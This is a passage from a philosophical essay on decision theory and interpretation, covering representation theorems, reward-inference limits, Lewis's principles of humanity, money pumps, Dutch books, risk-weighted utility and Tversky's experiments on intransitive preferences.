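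We can convincingly say that p and b describe the same state of mind on different scales, because b keeps all the gaps between credences in proportion. But Meacham and Weisberg offer another replacement, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which changes those proportions. It turns credences of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 into 0, 2 and 3, so the first gap is now twice the second instead of five times. Given a suitable rule, this function still fits the same preferences, because it keeps the credences in the same order.

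Zynda accepts that only the order of a person's credences is real. On this view, she can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People asked to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien would answer at once, but they might have to think about whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the credences in the first pair are far apart and those in the second are close together. This is a good reply, and it relies on how long people hesitate as well as on what they choose.

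### Representation and reality

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can't tell us what credences and utilities are. We could represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller who never gets tired, but that doesn't make the machine a human teller. Similarly, a theorem shows that we can represent someone as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show whether her choices come about that way. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems give us no reason to think that the probabilities we construct from a person's preferences are her degrees of belief.

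In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes has preferences that satisfy all the axioms. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the acts that keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before, which he no longer has.

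An interpretivist will ask what could make it true that Holmes wants to endanger Adler if he would always choose to protect her. Meacham and Weisberg answer that anyone who rules the case out must add an assumption linking preferences to beliefs and desires. If the assumption is a claim about how people's minds work, the evidence is against it, because people regularly violate the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. If it is a definition of "credence" and "utility", then most people have neither, and the terms no longer refer to the beliefs and desires we wanted to understand.

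This is a strong argument against inferring someone's beliefs and preferences from a theorem. It is less effective against Davidson's later view, because he required only that people be largely rational and used what they say as well as what they choose. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence and utility as theoretical notions that start from everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and to let psychologists find out how credence and utility work.

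### Reward and planner

So far the interpreter has assumed that people pursue what they want, even if badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what he could learn without this assumption. They were interested in machines that infer what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer.

They suppose that the observer already knows a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing more. He wants to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and represents all her rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with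 her behaviour if p(R) = π.

Every reward function passes this test with some planner, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Her behaviour therefore doesn't exclude any hypothesis about what she wants. Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple:

- She is perfectly rational. The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
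- She is perfectly anti-rational. The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She wants nothing. The reward is always 0, and her planner is just a list of what she does.

It is tempting to reply that a sensible account of her would be simpler than any of these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short program can recover her policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. So if c is the length of these extra steps,

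K(any of the three pairs) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

The value of c depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which c was enormous. But in any reasonable language the steps are short, so the three pairs are among the simplest.

They also show that simplicity can't tell a person's wants from their opposites. Define the planner −p so that, given any reward R, it does what p would do with −R. Then

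−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a woman always remembers her umbrella. The sensible account is that she wants to stay dry and is good at it. An account on which she wants to get wet and always fails is about as long and fits her behaviour equally well. Every sensible account of what someone wants has a counterpart like this, which reverses the person's preferences and makes her as bad at satisfying them as she first seemed good.

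Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results, but only conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the three extreme ones. Their main evidence is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy includes what she would pay for the chocolate but not how much of that price is a mistake, so an account that separates her wants from her biases has to add this information. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied a famous puzzle about gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

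Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. The paper calls these "normative assumptions" because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) concludes, more radically, that having certain preferences is not a fact about a person but an interpretation that others choose to adopt. Armstrong was answering a reader who accepted the result about abstract pairs, but suspected that simplicity would still distinguish a real person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Armstrong replied that the first interpretation seems simpler to us only because evolution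 has equipped us to model other people on ourselves. This may well explain why we find that interpretation natural, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what people want. The result shows that behaviour and simplicity don't determine someone's preferences, but something else might.

### Which differences count?

Interpreters sometimes have to redescribe the options, even though forbidding this would be the simplest way to make the norms less permissive. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describes a cyclist called Karl who sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather carry on than stop. If he discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. He has then chosen stopping over carrying on, reversing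 his earlier ranking. He isn't being inconsistent, because carrying on is a different option now that he thinks the other cyclist can't avoid him.

John Broome discusses a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the Alps. If home is a single option, his preferences are circular. If staying at home instead of going to Rome differs from staying at home instead of going mountaineering, he has a consistent ranking:

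home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Nobody could test all of this ranking by offering Maurice choices, because he can't choose between the first option and the last. Both are ways of staying at home, and which one he gets depends on what else he could have done.

Broome's rule is that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It seems rational to mind being a coward, so Maurice is consistent. The time on the clock is not in itself a reason to prefer one piece of fudge to another, so Cyril is inconsistent. Broome uses the rule to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. He argues that every set of preferences is coherent unless there is a limit on which differences matter, and that such a limit makes some preferences irrational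 whatever else a person prefers.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem already includes everything relevant. If so, we can't add cowardice to the description after seeing what Maurice chooses, and transitivity rules out some preferences even without Broome's proposal. This works for a theorist who writes down the problem himself, but an interpreter doesn't start with a complete description. He has to work out what matters to Maurice, partly from Maurice's choices.

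Broome's rule is also better suited to judging people than to interpreting them. Suppose a man won't sit in seat 13 at the theatre, although he doesn't believe anything bad would happen if he did. The rule treats sitting in seat 12 and sitting in seat 13 as the same outcome, so it implies that he should be indifferent between them. Perhaps he should be, but an interpreter who wants to know where he will sit should list them separately. For interpretation, it seems better to ask which differences a person cares about, and to require some evidence besides the choice that needs explaining. For instance, Maurice might blush when friends mention the Alps. But the interpreter has to start with some idea of what people are likely to care about, or he wouldn't know that the blushing was relevant.

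### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud. If he wants it for a pot plant, we can understand him, but if he just wants it and sees nothing good about having it, it is hard to understand what he means. Lewis took this as an example of a general limit on interpretation. He thought an interpreter should presume that people don't have basic desires of this kind, even if attributing one would fit everything they do.

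Elliott explains how this limit fits into Lewis's theory, which assigns beliefs and desires using principles of fit and principles of humanity. In his simplified model, credences P and utilities U fit Karl if, whatever evidence he might receive, he would then do what has the highest expected utility after updating P on that evidence. P and U must therefore make sense of what Karl would do given other evidence, as well as what he has actually done. For example, he may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run away if he did.

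But fit is still too easy. We could give a utility of 1 to every possible world in which Karl behaves just as he is disposed to and 0 to all the others, and this would fit him whatever his dispositions were. Lewis therefore added the principles of humanity, mainly to decide between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott distinguishes three limits:

- on basic desires, which exclude the craving for mud;
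- on what someone finds plausible before seeing any evidence;
- on what beliefs and desires can be about. For example, nobody has a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

According to Elliott, Lewis thought that an interpreter could make someone too rational. Everyday psychology leads us to expect people to be roughly rational and to make mistakes, and the best interpretation of Karl is the one that best matches this expectation. Elliott is defending Lewis against critics who think he chose whichever interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. By that standard, the trivial utility function would be an excellent choice, since it makes Karl perfectly rational.

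Another of Elliott's cases, from the philosopher Robert Williams, shows why limits on belief matter as well as limits on desire. Williams imagines a woman who is always certain that the thing she does is the only thing she can do. She trivially chooses the best of her options, so her behaviour alone can never rule out this interpretation. But it would be bizarre for anyone with ordinary experience to believe this at every moment of her life. If she had started with reasonable expectations and learned from what she saw, she would have noticed that she had other options.

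Lewis's remedy also rules out all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme pairs. The principles of fit exclude the anti-rational woman, because they require a person to do what has the highest expected utility. They don't exclude the woman who wants nothing, since all her options have the same expected utility. But the principles of humanity exclude her, because they limit which basic desires a person can lack as well as which she can have. They also exclude the perfectly rational woman who wants only to do whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, since Lewis's principles are the sort of normative assumptions they say we need.

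The remedy is much less useful for everyday disagreements. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis said very little about the principles of humanity beyond a few examples. They rule out the craving for mud, but they don't settle whether the shopper who drives across town enjoys a discount or is bad at comparing prices, since both are ordinary human traits. The limits are also only presumptions. People with the eating disorder pica sometimes crave soil, and a doctor who insisted that nobody could want to eat it would misunderstand them. In the postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", Lewis allows that several ways of assigning attitudes may do equally well. We could then attribute to Karl only the attitudes they agree on or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns to him.

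### Looking inside

Facts about the brain could settle some of these cases. Since Lewis identifies beliefs and desires with inner states, his interpreter can't invent a change of mind just to make the behaviour fit. If Cyril is in the same inner state at two o'clock as at noon, and in most people this state is a preference for fudge over honeycomb, then he hasn't changed his mind, whatever he chooses.

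This also makes sense of Holmes after the blow to his head. He could be in states that make most people want to put someone in danger, even though they no longer have that effect on him. Lewis can therefore agree with Meacham and Weisberg that a person's preferences may not reveal what he believes and wants. But Lewis can't accept that most people are like Holmes, because then the states would not typically have the effects that make them beliefs and desires.

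However, inner facts can't replace assumptions about what people want. Suppose neuroscientists find a signal in the woman's brain that is stronger for the options she later chooses. The signal seems to measure how much she wants each option, but an observer who thinks she is anti-rational could say that it measures how much she dislikes each one, and that she always picks what she dislikes most. He could say the same about everybody else, so comparing her with other people won't refute him. We reject his interpretation because part of what we mean by a desire is that it typically leads people towards what they want.

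The formal norms of consistency, transitivity and expected utility therefore need support from substantive norms about which tastes are likely to last, which differences are worth caring about, and what someone with a given history could sensibly believe or want. The substantive norms are less precise than the formal ones and apply less widely. Elliott thinks that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. An interpreter could still look for consistency in a Martian's choices, but he wouldn't know whether to reject an interpretation because it gave the Martian a craving for mud.

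## Why these norms and not weaker or different ones?

An argument that people ought to have transitive preferences may give an interpreter no reason to assume that they do. Similarly, drivers ought to keep to the speed limit, but someone who wants to know when a friend will arrive may do better to assume that she will exceed it. Meacham and Weisberg distinguish saying what credences and utilities are from justifying the claim that people ought to obey the laws of probability and maximise expected utility. Decision theorists have to do both. The best-known justifications are attempts to show that anyone who breaks these norms will be poorer, or less accurate, than she needs to be.

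### The money pump

Mr S., the academic with circular preferences, prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one, which pays the most, to the full one. Davidson and colleagues imagine a department head who exploits this. Suppose Mr S. holds the assistant post. He pays the head $25 for the associate post, then another $25 for the full professorship. The head then points out that Mr S. would rather have the assistant post, and offers to arrange that too. If Mr S. pays another $25, he is back where he started and $75 poorer.

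The story works only if Mr S. will pay for what he prefers. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay something to get it. The 1955 paper also has an argument that doesn't involve payment. A rational choice leaves no alternative that the chooser prefers, and Mr S. can't make one because he prefers another post to whichever one he takes.

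If Mr S. knows about all three offers in advance, he can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would return him to the assistant post, $75 poorer. He should therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second. He then pays $25 for a post that he prefers to his old one.

But Gustafsson describes another pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose Mr S. is a full professor, and the head asks for $25 to leave him alone. If he refuses, the head will offer to swap his post for the associate one at no charge, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant one, also at no charge. Mr S. knows that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers the assistant post to the full one. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave him with the assistant post, which he likes less, so if he doesn't pay now, he will end up as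 an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $25 less, so he pays for a post that he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Mr S. could resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that if this resolution changes his preferences, he has escaped by giving up his circular preferences, which the argument was meant to show he should do. If his preferences stay the same, he will have to turn down the assistant post at the end even though he prefers it. Mr S. might answer that he hates being exploited, so keeping his post without paying is worth more to him than the post alone. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about exploitation for its own sake.

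This last reply depends on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, as Broome's rule did for the man who avoids seat 13. Someone can reject the reply if they think a person may reasonably mind being made a fool of. The money pump is still good evidence that something is wrong with Mr S.'s preferences, but it doesn't show this from their structure alone.

### Dutch books

Suppose the woman with the umbrella has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. She therefore thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 20p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 80p. One ticket must win, so she pays him £1 and loses 20p whatever the weather.

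A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems. If a person's betting prices break the laws of probability, there is always a Dutch book against her. If her prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets guarantees her a loss. The argument needs both theorems, since obeying the laws to avoid a sure loss would be pointless if it left her just as exposed.

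She could refuse to bet, or she might never meet a bookmaker who noticed her mistake. And if he sold her the two tickets instead of buying them, she would be certain to make 20p. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He points out that this possibility seems to cancel the original argument, but that we can repair the argument by assuming that people accept bets they think are better than fair as well as those they think are exactly fair.

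Schwarz also objects that if the bettor cares about the total result of her bets, it isn't clear why she should accept each one that looks fair on its own. Once she has sold the first ticket, she can see that selling the second would guarantee a loss.

Avoiding losses can also conflict with following the evidence. Suppose she has no idea whether some long formula is a logical truth. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible. But if the formula is a logical truth, the laws of probability require a credence of 1, and a bookmaker who knew this could take her money. She would avoid that loss if she were certain of the formula, even with no reason to be.

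Defenders of the argument can reply that the loss is only a symptom. Together, the two tickets are worth £1, but she values them at 80p when she considers them separately. According to Buchak, the fault is usually thought to be valuing the same thing differently under different descriptions, rather than the practical risk of losing money. This version doesn't depend on bookmakers, but it assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), Pettigrew rejects both Dutch books and money pumps because they judge attitudes by the choices they lead to.

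### The accuracy argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) defends the laws of probability without relying on bets. Unlike a full belief, which is either right or wrong, a credence can be closer to the truth or further from it. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. Joyce argues that a rational person tries to make her credences as accurate as she can.

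One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. We count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, square the distance between that number and the credence, and take the average. Lower scores are better. The woman's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain score

if it rains: 1/2 × [(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.2)²] = 0.10

if it stays dry: 1/2 × [(0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.2)²] = 0.50

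If she changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, they score

if it rains: 1/2 × [(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)²] = 0.09

if it stays dry: 1/2 × [(0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)²] = 0.49

The new credences are more accurate whatever the weather, and she can know this before looking out of the window. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved more generally that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey the laws and have a better Brier score in every possible case.

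However, the result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we average the distances without squaring them, both pairs of credences score 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so she gains nothing by changing. Joyce thinks that an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz, which used the Brier score, assumed what it was meant to prove, so he sets out conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. He proves that, on every measure that meets them, credences that break the laws are less accurate than some alternative, whatever happens. The unsquared measure must violate at least one of these conditions, so anyone who finds it reasonable has to reject that condition.

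The accuracy argument avoids the worry about refusing to bet, but it doesn't help the woman with the long formula. A credence of 1 would be more accurate than her 0.5 if the formula is a logical truth, but she has no way of knowing that it is. The argument also supports only the laws of probability, not the requirements to have transitive preferences or to maximise expected utility.

### From agents to interpreters

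The money-pump, Dutch-book and accuracy arguments can't show that an interpreter must never attribute circular preferences or incoherent credences, because they are criticisms of attitudes that someone could have. The department head knows that Mr S.'s preferences are circular and uses them to predict what he will pay for. The bookmaker knows that the woman's credences add up to 0.8, and Joyce compares her credences with those she ought to have. The arguments are compatible with Davidson's weaker claim that people must be largely rational, but they don't support it.

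Buchak holds that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, even if one sometimes fails. She concludes that an interpreter should find the perfectly rational set of preferences closest to the person's own, and attribute the beliefs and desires that go with it. If rational people turned out to follow some rule other than expected utility, interpreters would have to use that rule instead.

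This would explain why an interpreter should care which norms are correct. But even if everyone aims at rationality, some people may consistently miss it, as an archer may always shoot slightly to the left. Anyone predicting where the arrow will land has to allow for that. Buchak agrees that a theory of action may need to include predictable mistakes, although she wouldn't use them to work out what a person believes and wants. So we still need to ask what an interpreter would lose by giving up each norm.

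### Transitivity and completeness

Without transitivity, an interpreter could predict far fewer choices. Suppose a woman has preferences among ten jobs, which form 45 pairs. If her preferences are transitive, nine comparisons between neighbouring jobs in her ranking settle the other 36. If they aren't, the interpreter may have to observe her choice from every pair, and even then he won't know what she would choose from all ten.

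He can tolerate exceptions if he finds some other rule that covers them. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Her preferences are circular, but we can easily understand them and predict which of any two cups she will choose.

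Completeness is easier to give up. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, so they apply completeness only to sets of things that people can compare. Jean-Paul Sartre's example is harder to set aside, because the man in it must either care for his mother or fight for his country.

Suppose a man can't decide whether to stay with his mother or go to fight, and someone offers him £50 to stay. If he was indifferent between the two options, he should now prefer to stay. If he can't compare them, he will prefer staying with the £50 to staying without it, but he still won't prefer either to fighting. An interpreter can therefore distinguish indifference from incomparability, and would make a worse prediction by insisting on a single utility for each option. The interpreter can instead attribute a set of rankings to the man,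 and say that he prefers one option to another only when all the rankings agree.

Gustafsson nevertheless defends completeness with a money pump. The man might swap staying for fighting, and then swap fighting for staying and paying £50. Neither exchange goes against his preferences, but he ends up where he started, £50 poorer. Nothing forces him to make these exchanges, so Gustafsson constructs a more complicated pump in which he has to pay. It relies on further principles about how to prepare for choices between incomparable options. Even if these principles are correct, they concern how the man ought to be, and an interpreter who fills the gaps in his preferences will misdescribe him.

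### Credences without precise numbers

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow, in unknown proportions. As Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961, many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes up than if a black one does. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If we try to explain these choices with ordinary credences, the first implies that P(red) > P(black), and the second implies that

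P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

so P(black) > P(red). No credences that obey the laws of probability fit both choices.

An interpreter can make sense of these bets by no longer assuming that each credence is a single number. He might say that a woman's credence in black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and that she judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. This chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so she bets on "black or yellow". Buchak notes that some philosophers defend imprecise credences because evidence is often too thin to support an exact number. This description is less precise than one that gives exact credences, but it matches what the woman knows about the urn.

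### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais used four gambles to challenge independence, the axiom about mixing the same third lottery into two options. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
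| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably leave them with nothing, and D has a much bigger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

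No utilities can fit both preferences. Let u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and write x for u($1 million). If a person who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

x > 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × x

which means that 0.11x > 0.10. If she prefers D to C, then 0.10 > 0.11x.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses. We can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the options. For example, we could redescribe them by saying that getting nothing is worse in B than in D because she would be disappointed in B. An interpreter who does this needs other evidence of her disappointment, for the same reason that he needs other evidence that Maurice fears being a coward.

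Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that the preferences are irrational. The method is easiest to see in a simpler case. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is 1/3. If she reaches the toss, someone will offer her $1 million instead, and she will accept. She can see in advance that this turns her ticket into a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less. So she will pay to prevent the offer, although she could keep her original ticket for free by refusing the offer when it comes.

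### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak thinks the Allais preferences can be rational, and gives a different rule for choosing. It is easiest to understand if we first rewrite expected utility as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) does. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The gamble is worth at least u₁, since that is the least it can give. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well:

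EU = u₁ + P(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each probability p in this formula with r(p), where r is a function that represents how the person treats risk:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed calls r a third parameter alongside probability and utility. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because a 1/2 chance of an improvement counts for only 1/4 of its value.

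This weighting can explain the Allais choices. If u($1 million) = 0.5, then

REU(A) = 0.5

REU(B) = 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.495

REU(C) = 0.11² × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

REU(D) = 0.10² × 1 = 0.01

She prefers A to B and D to C. A fall from certainty to a 99% chance matters to her far more than a fall from 11% to 10%.

An interpreter can use this rule to work out what people want, but he will get different answers. Return to the woman who likes £40 for certain exactly as much as £100 on a fair coin and nothing otherwise. Expected utility gave u(£40) = 0.5, on a scale where u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. If she instead weights risk by r(p) = p², then

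u(£40) = (1/2)² × 1 = 0.25

On the first account, the first £40 is worth as much to her as the next £60, so money matters less to her the more she has. On the second, the next £60 is worth three times as much to her as the first £40, though it is only one and a half times as much money, so money matters more to her the more she has. On this account, she accepts so little for the gamble because she is very cautious.

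Her credence in rain comes out the same on both accounts. She also likes £15 for certain as much as £40 on a fair coin, and as much as £100 if it rains. With the new weighting,

u(£15) = (1/2)² × 0.25 = 0.0625

P(rain)² × 1 = 0.0625

so P(rain) = 0.25, as Ramsey's method found. This agreement depends on the particular weighting. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, for example, her credence in rain would be about 0.23. But an interpreter can avoid the problem by comparing bets with the same prizes, as Savage did, because with any of these weightings she will bet on whichever event she thinks more likely.

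Further choices can show which account of her utilities fits better. If £68 for certain matches a fair coin toss between £100 and £40, expected utility implies, as before, that £40 matches a toss between £68 and £15. With the weighting p², u(£68) is 0.4375, and the toss between £68 and £15 is worth

0.0625 + 1/4 × (0.4375 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.156

which is less than the 0.25 that £40 is worth. She should therefore prefer the £40. An interpreter who assumed expected utility from the start might dismiss this choice as a mistake, when it fits her other choices perfectly well.

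### Minimal rationality

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued for a much weaker standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He pointed out that nobody could keep all their beliefs consistent. Even a computer that checked each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could test only about 138 logically independent beliefs for consistency in twenty billion years. People have many more beliefs than that.

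Cherniak therefore required only that a person do some of the things that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires, draw some of the obvious conclusions, and sometimes remove an inconsistency. Someone who never did any of this would have no beliefs. By this standard, the boy who gives the wrong change at the lemonade stand can still have beliefs, and so can Oscar, the engineer who didn't foresee the explosion.

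However, the standard is too weak to predict much. Suppose a woman believes her keys are in her coat or her car, then finds they aren't in her coat. If we know only that she draws some of the obvious conclusions from her beliefs, we can't say whether she will look in the car. To address this, Cherniak added a theory of which inferences people find easy. We can then expect her to conclude that the keys are in the car, but not to discover a new theorem. Unlike the laws of logic, this theory has to come from psychology, and it might differ for another kind of thinker.

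### The principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed another standard, the principle of humanity, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter should assume that the connections between a person's beliefs, her desires and the world are as similar to his own as possible. In practice, the interpreter asks what he would think or want in her place.

In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who tried to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible would conclude that Paul was talking about the man in the garden. It makes much more sense to say that Paul has a false belief about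 the man in front of him, because anyone in his position might have made the same mistake.

The principle also helps with preferences. Someone who feels the attraction of a guaranteed million dollars can understand the Allais choices before he has decided whether they are rational. But his judgement is reliable only to the extent that he resembles the person he is interpreting. If he has never been afraid of heights, he may badly underestimate how much Maurice would pay to avoid the Alps. And the principle helps him little with a Martian, or with a creature that sees every consequence of its beliefs at once.

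Imagining oneself in the woman's place also doesn't produce numbers. An interpreter who does this may realise that she doubts it will rain, but he won't discover that her credence is 0.25. He needs a rule for how credences and utilities combine to work that out.

### Does attribution require expected utility?

Without some rule connecting what people want to what they do, an interpreter couldn't exclude the hypothesis that the woman always tries to get what she likes least. But a rule much weaker than expected utility is enough to exclude it. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. A person who cares about getting what she wants should prefer the dominant gamble. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that Buchak's rule always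 respects this principle because r is always increasing, so a better chance of a better outcome always raises a gamble's value. He also cites Christian Tarsney's suggestion that this may be the only principle all reasonable decision theories share.

Stochastic dominance alone wouldn't let an interpreter assign exact utilities, because it doesn't determine how to weigh a better chance of one outcome against a worse chance of another. Expected utility is one rule for weighing them, but not the only one. Buchak points out that different sets of weaker axioms yield credences without utilities, utilities without credences, or both with a different rule for combining them. An interpreter can therefore give up expected utility and still describe what people believe and want in considerable detail.

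Expected utility is still convenient because the interpreter doesn't have to measure a person's attitude to risk separately, so he needs fewer observations. It also works well when r(p) is close to p. But this doesn't show that the utilities it assigns are right. If a utility only summarises someone's choices, the interpreter can use whichever scheme summarises them best. If it measures how strongly she wants something, he should also look for evidence that doesn't involve risk. For example, he could find out how long the woman would work to earn £40, and how much longer she would then work to raise it to £100.

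## What happens to attribution when people break the norms?

The imaginary Mr S. took the post with the higher rank unless the difference in pay was large, so his preferences formed a circle. In the 1960s, Amos Tversky looked for real people who choose this way. Earlier experimenters, including Davidson and Marschak, had looked for reliable circles in people's preferences and found none. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky suggested that they had failed partly because they had not designed their options to produce circles. He designed a set of gambles that he expected to produce them.

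### Five gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each gamble has a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. On average a pays $1.46 and e pays $1.83. Tversky printed the prize on a card but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily compare prizes but could hardly see the difference between 7/24 and 8/24. He expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when they compared a with e.

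Tversky held a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices, and let them play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Subject 3 chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 16 times, c over d 19 times and d over e every time. But he chose e over a 15 times. A simple rule fits his choices across all ten pairs. When the chances of winning differed by 1/12 or less, he usually took the gamble with the larger prize. When they differed by 1/8, his choices were split, and when they differed by 1/6, as they do between a and e, he usually took the gamble with the better chance.

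Six of the eight students had circles in their most frequent choices. One described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, but did not think it would make his preferences circular. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky showed one of these students his circular choices, and the student said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

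Tversky doubted that these students were irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually works well, unless someone has built the options to exploit this method. He thought people also compare options this way outside the laboratory. A man buying a $2,089 car might add power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car and realises that he would rather have the basic one.

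### Circular preferences or changing ones?

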